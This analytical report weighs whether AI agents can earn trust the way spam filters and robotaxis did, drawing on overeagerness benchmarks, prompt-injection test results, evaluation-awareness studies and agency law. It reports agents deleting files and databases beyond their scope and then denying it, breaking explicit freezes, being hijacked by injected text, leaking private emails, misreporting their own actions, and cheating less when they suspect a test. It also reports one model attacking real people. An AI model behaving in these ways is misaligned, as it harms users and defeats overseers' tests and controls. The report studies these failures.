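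### How often agents overstep in tests

Unlike incident reports, tests can count successes as well as failures. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did anything beyond what was asked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files, and a file with the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the password file. An agent that does this has finished the tidying but caused serious damage.

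The full test has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Each scenario contains traps, which are out-of-scope actions that a program can detect. A run counts as overeager if the agent takes at least one of these actions. The table shows the share of overeager runs for three models, each used inside four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
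| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which is built to ask before it continues. A model's good record in one product therefore may not carry over to another. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others did, so its caution had no visible downside. However, its overeager rates exclude runs that timed out.

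These rates probably overstate how often the agents failed in these scenarios. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether agents overstep less when the request states what they may touch. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request stated these limits, but did so in 13 (17.1%) when the researchers removed them. The rate rose similarly for the other two models. But those scenarios were hand-picked, and in the larger set, where the researchers also varied other features at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

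*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. It searched for scenarios that would bring out the behaviour, so a higher figure is to be expected.

No test of this kind measures how often agents overstep in daily use, because the researchers put a trap in every scenario. If one real task in 1,000 contained a similar trap and the agent fell into it 10% of the time, close to the 10.8% average that Qu and colleagues found, one task in 10,000 would go wrong. A user who delegated 20 tasks a week would wait almost ten years, on average, for her first failure. People had downloaded Muse three million times by late September. If each download represented one such user, there would be 6,000 failures a week. Alarming stories could therefore appear steadily even if most users never saw a failure.

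### Whether agents ask first

Most of the six failures would have been harmless if the agent had stopped to ask the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models stop to ask. Pochampally also led the OpenClaw study of delegation regret.

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ninety-six scenarios form pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a file to the bin or deletes it permanently. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and Pochampally compared their choices with the majority view of three computer science students.

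The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back, and the models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. The students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, so many of these "errors" are cases where reasonable people disagree.

When the user hadn't asked for an action, all ten models' willingness to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. They were stricter about this than the students. Making an action irreversible lowered their willingness by 17 to 63 points, although some of those comparisons also changed something else. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. That is worrying for an agent that writes to landlords or buyers, since the students who used OpenClaw most wanted to approve the one action that another person would see.

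Models were also less careful when they had to do the task themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than it had when judging the same situations. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking 47.5% of the time to 4.2%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the cause is unknown. The models probably didn't ask less because they chose safer actions that needed no permission, since they called the tool from the original proposal 60% to 84% of the time, and reviewers judged that nearly all of a sample of those calls carried out the intended action. A company that tests its agent by asking what it would do may therefore overestimate how often the agent will check with the user before acting.

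When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules, they followed them almost perfectly, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. This seems to conflict with the cases of Lemkin's freeze and Yue's instruction to wait, where agents broke rules that were also explicit. The most likely reason is that the test scenarios are short, whereas Yue's rule disappeared partway through a long session. Replit's agent also ran on models from a year earlier.

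Pochampally summarises another test, AuthorizationBench, which builds its tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure to finish the task than under prompt injection. Agents that asked the user before acting overstepped less.

### What users did next

There is little evidence about how failures change users' trust, and most of it is what a few people said within days of a failure. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin said he "will never trust @Replit again", apparently while he still thought the data was permanently lost. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund.

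Other users seem to have kept using AI agents. The Verge ended its item on PocketOS by remarking that "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning that people there had gone back to having AI write their software. The remark was offhand, but it is consistent with the company having recovered its data. Smith said the eggs were the first real-world consequence he had experienced from an AI's mistake, and he sounds more amused than distrustful.

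The clearest examples of narrowing an agent's permissions come from companies. PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, added a delay before deletions take effect. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring, and said it was changing how it trains Claude.

The people in these stories are also unusual. They include a software entrepreneur, a technology reviewer, an investor and a director of AI safety research, who all have an audience for a story about an agent going wrong and professional reasons to keep using new tools. Someone who loses a deposit and deletes the app without posting about it would not appear in these reports. Spinellis argues that people judge a new technology by its most alarming failures. If so, stories like these would drive users away, but no usage figures show whether they did.

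Most of the consumers Blackbox surveyed predicted that after a costly mistake they would keep the agent but stop letting it handle money. Providers could test this prediction by using records they probably already have to compare the permissions users grant in the weeks before and after a failure.

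## Where the comparisons fail for agents that take consequential actions

The analogy holds only if agents resemble spam filters and robotaxis in the respects that matter. A spam filter could not have given out Matt Robb's address, and a robotaxi could not have deleted PocketOS's database. The table compares the three kinds of system in six respects.

| | Spam filter | Robotaxi | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
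| Range of tasks | One decision per message | One job, in a stated operating domain | Whatever its tools allow |
| Undoing a mistake | Usually possible, if the user looks in time | Impossible after a serious crash | Possible for some actions only |
| What an attacker gains by fooling it | A delivered junk message | Little, in most cases | The use of its owner's access |
| Whether users can see whose interests it serves | Mostly, by opening both folders | Mostly, by watching the route | Rarely, because they don't see the options it rejected |
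| Whether it may act differently in a test | No | No sign of it | Yes, for some models |
| Whether many copies can fail together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The range of tasks

Unlike an agent, whose job changes with each request, a robotaxi has one job. It makes thousands of decisions on every trip, but they are all part of that job, and almost everyone agrees on what counts as doing it badly.

Two tasks can look alike but need different abilities. The tenant's agent would email her landlord both to arrange a plumber's visit and to negotiate the rent. Both sides want the plumber to come, and if the agent gets the day wrong, the tenant finds out when nobody turns up. But they want opposite things when they negotiate the rent. The landlord may bluff, and a bad deal looks much like a good one because both end in a signed lease. Three hundred well-arranged visits would therefore be very weak evidence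 that the agent can negotiate.

Nobody has to trust an agent with everything, though. A company could build one that only arranges appointments, and it could build a track record at that, as a spam filter does at sorting mail. This is probably the best way to defend the comparison. USV's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a list of questions from a venture capital firm, raises the more ambitious possibility that agents could prove themselves on smaller tasks before taking on complex ones. That works if the complex task needs the same abilities as the smaller ones, as when an agent goes from booking single flights to booking a trip with three, but not if it goes from scheduling to negotiation.

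A track record for one type of task also takes longer to build. A user who delegates 20 actions a week needs 15 weeks to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. If she splits those actions evenly among ten types of task, she needs nearly three years to show this for every type. Providers can pool results from many users, but only for tasks that many users share.

An agent given a narrow task also needs narrow powers. The landlord asked about the plumber and raised the rent in the same email, so an agent that can write to him freely can go from arranging the plumber's visit to discussing the rent. If it could only offer him times from her calendar through a booking page, it could not accept the new rent, but it would also be much less useful. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes flexibility, the ability to work with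 many different tools and systems, as a fundamental motive for developing agents.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Agents can make mistakes that users can't undo, which is the difference from spam filters that people usually point to first. The tenant can move a message out of her junk folder, but she can't take back an email that her landlord has read. Irreversibility alone isn't enough to rule out handing a task to software, however. A fatal robotaxi crash can't be undone either, yet regulators license the cars and people choose to ride in them.

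A passenger could die in a crash whether a person or a computer is driving, so to decide whether to accept a robotaxi's risk, she only needs to know which is less likely to crash. Teoh and colleagues could estimate that because police had recorded human drivers' crashes for years. Passengers may choose robotaxis for other reasons, but they would be justified in choosing them for their lower crash risk on the roads the study covers.

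Most tasks people give to agents have no such baseline. Suppose an agent commits its user to something she didn't intend in one reply out of every 500. If people who write their own replies do this once in 200, delegating 10,000 replies would cut the number of unwanted commitments from 50 to 20. If they do it once in 5,000, delegating would raise the number from 2 to 20. The agent's record is the same in both cases, and careless emails have no equivalent of police crash reports, so users can't tell whether delegating reduces or increases unwanted commitments.

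Researchers could fill this gap by, for example, giving the same letters to people and to agents and having lawyers count the unintended commitments in the replies. The robotaxi precedent supports accepting irreversible risk from agents only if someone measures it against the risk when people do the same work.

The possible loss is also harder to limit. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can buy things could also drain the account. A spending cap would prevent that, but there is no equivalent cap on what an agent can promise in an email.

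An approval step avoids some of these problems because it lets the user catch a mistake before it becomes irreversible. But *Why AI Agents Fill Me with Dread*, an opinion piece on TidBITS, a site about Apple products, argues that anyone who has to check an agent's work carefully might as well do the job themselves. Its author double-checks and triple-checks travel bookings because an error could mean missing part of a conference.

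Whether that is true depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the task. Let *T* be the time the task would take the user, *C* the time she needs to check the agent's work, and *p* the chance that she finds it wrong and has to do the task herself. With the agent she spends *C* + *pT* on average, so delegating saves time when

*C* < (1 − *p*)*T*.

If a user takes 20 minutes to find a flight and the agent gets it wrong 10% of the time, delegating saves her time as long as checking the agent's choice takes less than 18 minutes. Reading a proposed itinerary takes about two minutes. But if she won't believe the flight is the cheapest until she has repeated the search, checking also takes 20 minutes, and she saves no time even if the agent is always right.

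The argument in TidBITS therefore applies to tasks where checking the result means redoing the work, whatever the stakes. It doesn't apply to a three-sentence reply to a landlord, which matters a great deal but takes seconds to read. The formula also leaves out the time spent explaining the task, though the author expects that to be considerable too.

### People who try to fool the system

Spammers have always adapted to filters, but a spammer who fools a filter only gets a junk message into the inbox. Even if the message is a scam, somebody still has to fall for it, whereas an agent fooled by an attacker does what the attacker wants itself, using its owner's accounts and permissions.

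Attackers usually hijack agents through prompt injection, which works because a language model receives both its user's request and everything else it reads as text, and has to work out which text to obey. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email with a hidden instruction to send out all recent internal messages. The danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and take actions, because it can then pass the data on.

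Anthropic published success rates for such attacks when it released its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The rates come from a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with several AI developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart. In the test's 28 scenarios, an attacker tries to make a model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. The test uses 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. The table shows how often an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed.

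| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an obvious interest in ranking well. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its rivals' models may have had some, so the method doesn't clearly favour Claude. All these companies have since released newer models.

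If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%. Some combinations of task and attack must therefore be much more dangerous than others, so the average is a poor guide to the risk of any particular task.

How secure an agent appears also depends on whether one counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In a separate test on programming tasks, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Extra safeguards reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their target and risk detection with each attempt. But the automated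 attacker had practised on older models, so one that could practise on Opus 5 might do better.

A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the programming test, where the attacker got through in only 7 scenarios, but worse in Gray Swan's. VentureBeat reported a larger difference between settings in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

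These rates are falling quickly, and someone could reasonably expect prompt injection, like spam, to become much less of a nuisance without disappearing. In the programming test, attempts succeeded about 12 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. Anthropic describes this result as performance in its own software, so some safeguards may have been on.

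Even so, an agent that resisted every attack in 129 scenarios could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of similar ones. That estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but attackers look for whatever the test missed. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can therefore give a false sense of security. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

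Agents also have to meet a higher standard than spam filters did, because each successful attack can do more harm. A filter that stops 99.8% of spam is excellent, since its user can deal with the rest in a few seconds, but an agent that resists 99.8% of attacks may still be too risky to connect to a bank account. Its owner can reduce the harm by limiting what it can access, for example by not letting an agent that reads strangers' emails make payments.

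### Whose interests the agent serves

Someone who sends an agent shopping usually sees only what it chose. If the agent picks a more expensive shop because that shop pays the agent's provider a commission, the goods still arrive and the user sees nothing wrong. By contrast, a passenger who knows the city can see whether a robotaxi is taking an unnecessarily long route, and if an email provider lets its own adverts past the spam filter, the user sees them in the inbox.

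A provider whose agents shortchange people should lose customers to competitors only if those customers notice the worse deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants mostly didn't notice. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

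Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods from only one. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Nobody told the participants about this.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, got worse deals. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

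Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's overall results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Some people may have slightly preferred the better agent's results, but most didn't notice a disadvantage worth about 12% of the average price.

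Participants also had a better chance of noticing the difference than a real customer would, because they saw the results of all four markets before they answered. Someone who sends an agent shopping sees only one result. Anthropic could detect the difference only because it had sold the same items through both models.

No agent in this experiment was disloyal. Haiku was worse at haggling, and people may not have cared much about two or three dollars. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and there were so few that the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in satisfaction. But customers who don't notice a bad deal won't switch providers because of it, whether the cause is a weak model or a hidden commission.

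Firmer instructions didn't help either. People who told their agents to negotiate hard were no more likely to sell, and they paid no less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. So the tenant might feel well represented after telling her agent to fight the rent increase, even if the instruction makes no difference to the result.

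Other software has dealt with this problem better. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026), an essay on internet standards, uses the example of web browsers, which engineers call "user agents" because they represent the user to each website. Standards bodies decide in public what a browser lets a website do. Every user gets the same protection without negotiating with each site, and can switch browsers. AI agents have no agreed role of this kind and, according to the essay, users have "little assurance" that an agent works for them as it claims to.

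The essay acknowledges that browsers have failed their users too, as when Google kept data from Chrome's private browsing mode. It also predicts that agents will do well inside companies, where contracts govern their behavior. The argument is strongest for people like the tenant, who use an agent they didn't build and can't negotiate its terms.

USV asks whether people will have to pay for a subscription before they can trust an agent. A subscription would give the provider less reason to take money from sellers, but the provider would still have a conflict of interest if it also ran a shop or sold advertising.

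### Knowing that it is being tested

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A spam filter gives a message the same score whether or not anyone is testing it, but an agent that suspects a test can take that into account when deciding what to do.

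Test results are weaker evidence of how an agent will act in everyday use if the agent behaves differently in situations it classifies as real. No number of faultless test runs will reveal that difference.

There is some evidence that some agents cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious way to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one such task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

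Anthropic's own, broader audit of Mythos 5.2 found that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

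In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the natural fear that models behave better when they suspect a test. If that holds more widely, test results may make agents look less safe than they are.

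Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference by itself, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its behaviour. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

This result and peralice's both suggest that an agent's behaviour in a test depends partly on what it infers about the test's purpose. The two results seem to conflict, but the line in peralice's experiment mentioned agents' behaviour as well as the benchmark, which gave the model a good hint about that purpose. A developer who doesn't know what the agent has inferred can't tell whether the test makes it look safer or less safe than it is.

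Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates a July 2026 exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation.

Records of real use, such as Waymo's, avoid much of this problem. OpenAI makes the same point about its own models, but adds that users' conversations are private, so the best evidence about how a model behaves is often available only to the company that built it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a partial remedy for new models. The method starts with real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and uses them to simulate how the new model would behave after release. A more realistic simulation gives the model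 fewer signs that it is being tested. But the method requires access to those conversations, so outsiders can't easily use it.

### Many copies failing together

Agents do resemble robotaxis in one respect, because a single cause can make thousands of copies fail at once, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. Spam filters can also fail this way. A provider that wrongly starts treating a bank's messages as spam may hide them from all its customers at once.

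With agents, an attacker can cause such a failure deliberately. Anthropic notes that one piece of text on a public webpage or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. If the text worked on one agent in 500 and 100,000 agents read the page, 200 would follow the text's instructions. But if those agents all ran the same model with the same settings, they might well react alike, and almost none or almost all of them could follow the instructions.

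An average failure rate does not show whether agents fail independently or all at once. Suppose 100,000 people each use an agent every day, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten people suffer one every day, and the provider can soon estimate the rate. If all the agents fail together, the first failure comes after 27 years on average and affects all 100,000 people on the same day. After one year, there would still be a 96% chance that the provider had seen no failures.

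A company that finds a fault in shared software can correct every copy with one update, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver overnight. This advantage is a good reason to accept some shared faults in a spam filter, where users can still retrieve most of the messages. It helps less with agents that send emails and make payments, because an update doesn't undo the actions they have already taken.

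### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, cite risks like these to argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it decides how to use a tool; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

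A review of research, surveys and product descriptions listed the benefits and risks of agents for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust. It concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. For example, an agent may act on a wrong answer that a chatbot would only display, and then build further steps on the result. Misplaced trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to accept a mistake from a system that is usually right.

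The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked separate warning systems against each other and found the error. The case is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one about agents in general, since few decisions are as catastrophic and rare.

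The proposal is narrower than the title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems, which people partly control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They object to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", because such systems might override human control. It isn't clear which products that covers. Their highest level of autonomy includes any model that creates and runs new code, which would include the coding agents programmers already use every day. But the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude most of those agents from the objection, as long as their constraints hold.

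Whether an agent writes code is also a doubtful test of whether its actions are consequential. The tenant's agent renewed her lease without writing any code. It only needed permission to send an email, which puts it below the level of autonomy that the paper argues against. An agent that writes and runs code on an offline computer with nothing valuable on it would be more autonomous by this measure but far less dangerous to her.

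Waymo's robotaxis aren't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, because they don't write their own code and can drive only where their operating domain allows. But passengers give up all control of the driving, and the IIHS study suggests that this made crashes less likely on the streets it covered. Giving up control creates new risks, as Mitchell and colleagues say, but it also removes the risks of human error. They mention that agents don't get hungry, tired or moody, yet they don't try to measure whether the benefit outweighs the harm for any particular task.

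Mitchell and colleagues summarise the larger claims made by people who favour full autonomy. Some think that building complete agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should still keep some control over it. This reply is reasonable for climate change and hunger, since a system could presumably help with either even if people could stop it. It is less convincing where speed matters or people's own mistakes are the problem, because a person who can override the system can also override it wrongly.

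A more everyday argument against too much caution is that it deprives people of help they would value. Anthropic's employees let their agents trade without an approval step, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, and Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way in the real world. Still, most participants said they would do it again, and many of the deals were so small that asking permission might have been more trouble than a bad deal.

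If the tenant takes 30 seconds to review each action, and one action in 1,000 is a mistake she would catch, she spends more than eight hours reviewing for every mistake she prevents. That time is well spent if the mistake is another year's lease at a higher rent, but not if it is a newsletter in the wrong folder.

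## Liability, regulation and outside inspection

Few people inspect a lift before they step into it, because they assume that someone else has. A user who reviews everything her AI agent does spends her own time to stay safe. She could review less if an outside body protected her, such as a regulator with the power to withdraw the agent, an insurer that covered its mistakes, or a court that would make its provider pay for them.

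### Trusting a friend and trusting a service

Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in somebody's character, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably, whatever their motives. Someone who wants a parcel taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Morals and reputation make the friend dependable, while the post office is dependable mostly because of laws and security technology. Only social trust can support a worldwide delivery company.

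Schneier, a security specialist, argues that people regularly mistake services for friends and that AI will make this mistake more common. An agent talks like a person and learns a lot about its user. If it recommends a hotel warmly and confidently, the user may not wonder whether the hotel paid for the recommendation. Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they work both for their users and for the companies that own them.

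The essay gives no measurements of how often people make this mistake, but it does suggest another explanation for trust in earlier technologies. A robotaxi passenger doesn't need to know the crash rate if she believes that someone who does know it would take dangerous cars off the road. Some of what looks like trust in the car may therefore be trust in the regulator. The JD Power and GrowSF polls included no questions about this, so they can't show how much of the trust is in the regulator.

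Spam filters fit the idea less well, because people relied on them with hardly any legal protection. When a filter apparently deleted a court order in Florida, the court left the loss with the law firm that had chosen the filter. Schneier counts the undo button as a security mechanism, so the junk folder, which lets users recover misfiled mail, may have done for email some of what regulators do for cars.

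### What stands behind a robotaxi

A robotaxi company in California needs permits, and the state can withdraw them, as it did to Cruise in 2023 and to Waymo, for freeways, in 2026. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, has required the same since 2021. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and then fix the defect at no charge.

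These powers make up for some of the weaknesses of a track record. Measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but a regulator can act on a handful of incidents if they show that something is wrong. California banned Waymo from freeways after a pattern of such incidents, which no single passenger could have spotted.

However, the federal reporting system requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether a person was supervising the car, according to IIHS. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes serious enough to report to the police between 2021 and 2024. Its crash rate was about half that of human drivers if its cars drove 5 million miles in that time, but more than twice the human rate if they drove 1 million. The president of IIHS, David Harkey, says the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale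 expansion".

Nobody needs a permit to release an AI agent that can send email and spend money. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but an agent deleting a database or signing an unwanted lease would not normally qualify.

### What the law expects of a human agent

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain the American rules in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. The principal delegates, the agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and the third party is whoever the agent deals with. In the tenant's case, these would be the tenant, her assistant and her landlord.

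An agent's actual authority includes what the principal said and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. Choosing a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75 is probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss stressed urgency and said nothing about price.

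The same test applies to the lease. A reasonable human assistant told to "reply to the landlord" would hardly conclude that the tenant had agreed to another year at a higher rent, so renewing would exceed the assistant's authority. The tenant might still be bound, because under the doctrine of apparent authority a principal may have to honour a deal if her own conduct led the third party to believe she had approved it. The landlord received an acceptance from the tenant's own email address and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

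If the assistant were human, the tenant could then try to recover her loss. Agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of their own. They must also take reasonable care, pass on important information and stay within their authority. An agent who breaks these duties may lose pay or have to compensate the principal.

### Whether software fits

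Some legal scholars want the law to treat software agents much as it treats human ones. Desai and Riedl disagree, because software can't consent to a relationship and doesn't fear a lawsuit. They use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve by other means. An online agent usually has to go through a shop's application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The API can reject an order that lacks proof of authority or exceeds a spending limit, so it can enforce a $50 limit that a human agent could ignore.

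This works well for purchases with clear limits, but it doesn't help much with the landlord, because the agent can write anything in an email. An API also can't detect that a valid order, such as one for 72 eggs, is unwanted. Desai and Riedl accept that engineering has a gap here, and argue that developers should train agents in something like the duty of loyalty and have them explain what they are about to do while the user can still stop it.

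Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more pessimistic. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but several companies may shape what an AI agent does: one trains the model, another runs it, and a third builds the product around it. The user can't see most of their instructions. Cheong and colleagues then argue that agents fail each of the main duties:

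- Loyalty requires an agent to know whom it works for. In one study they cite, agents handed over 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts and medical records after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.
- Disclosure requires it to report accurately on itself. One agent said it had deleted certain names when they were still in its current session.
- Care requires a standard of competent work. Lawyers and brokers have licensing exams and malpractice cases to define one, but AI agents have only benchmarks, which rank models without establishing what is acceptable.
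- Obedience requires it to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, and agents do neither consistently.

Most of this evidence shows that AI agents sometimes fail, but so do human agents. The stronger argument is that human agents face consequences when they fail. A dishonest broker can lose money, reputation and even freedom, and fear of this keeps many brokers honest. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so making the software itself liable would achieve nothing.

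That argument doesn't protect the companies, which have a lot to lose. Cheong and colleagues want liability to rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Because an outsider can rarely show which company caused a failure, they suggest that courts could sometimes presume fault unless the company holding the evidence disproves it. They also want agents to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. The two papers agree that software isn't an agent in the legal sense, but differ on how far online commerce already fills the gap this leaves.

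### Who pays for a mistake

When a company's software misinforms a customer, the company is likely to be responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

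The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a business's software misleading a customer, and doesn't settle what happens when a customer's own agent misleads a business or makes a bad deal for the customer.

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the harm. The statute does not determine whether the developer or the user should pay.

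In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes it easier to claim for defects, but it covers only injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, not purely financial loss. A European might have a claim under it if her agent deleted her private emails, but not if it overpaid for a flight. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules on contracts made by AI agents. The rules, which are not yet law, would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

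### Payments by card and by agent

Card payments show how rules can let people deal with strangers they have no reason to trust. Desai and Riedl describe how one of them ordered two DVDs from an unknown seller on Amazon in 2009. The discs never arrived, and he worried that the seller had his card number. Amazon told him it never passed card details to sellers. Card companies and shopping platforms also refund many buyers whose goods don't turn up, so the buyer needs to trust only the card company or the platform.

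American law limits how much an account holder can lose to a thief, but it protects her much less if she gave someone access herself. The table shows how the law would apply to the tenant if she banked in the United States.

| What happens | What she can lose |
|---|---|
| A thief uses her stolen credit card | $50 at most |
| A thief uses her stolen debit card | $50 at most, if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it |
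| A relative she lent her debit card to overspends | Everything the relative spends until she tells the bank to stop |
| Her AI agent overspends from her bank account | Probably the same as with the relative |
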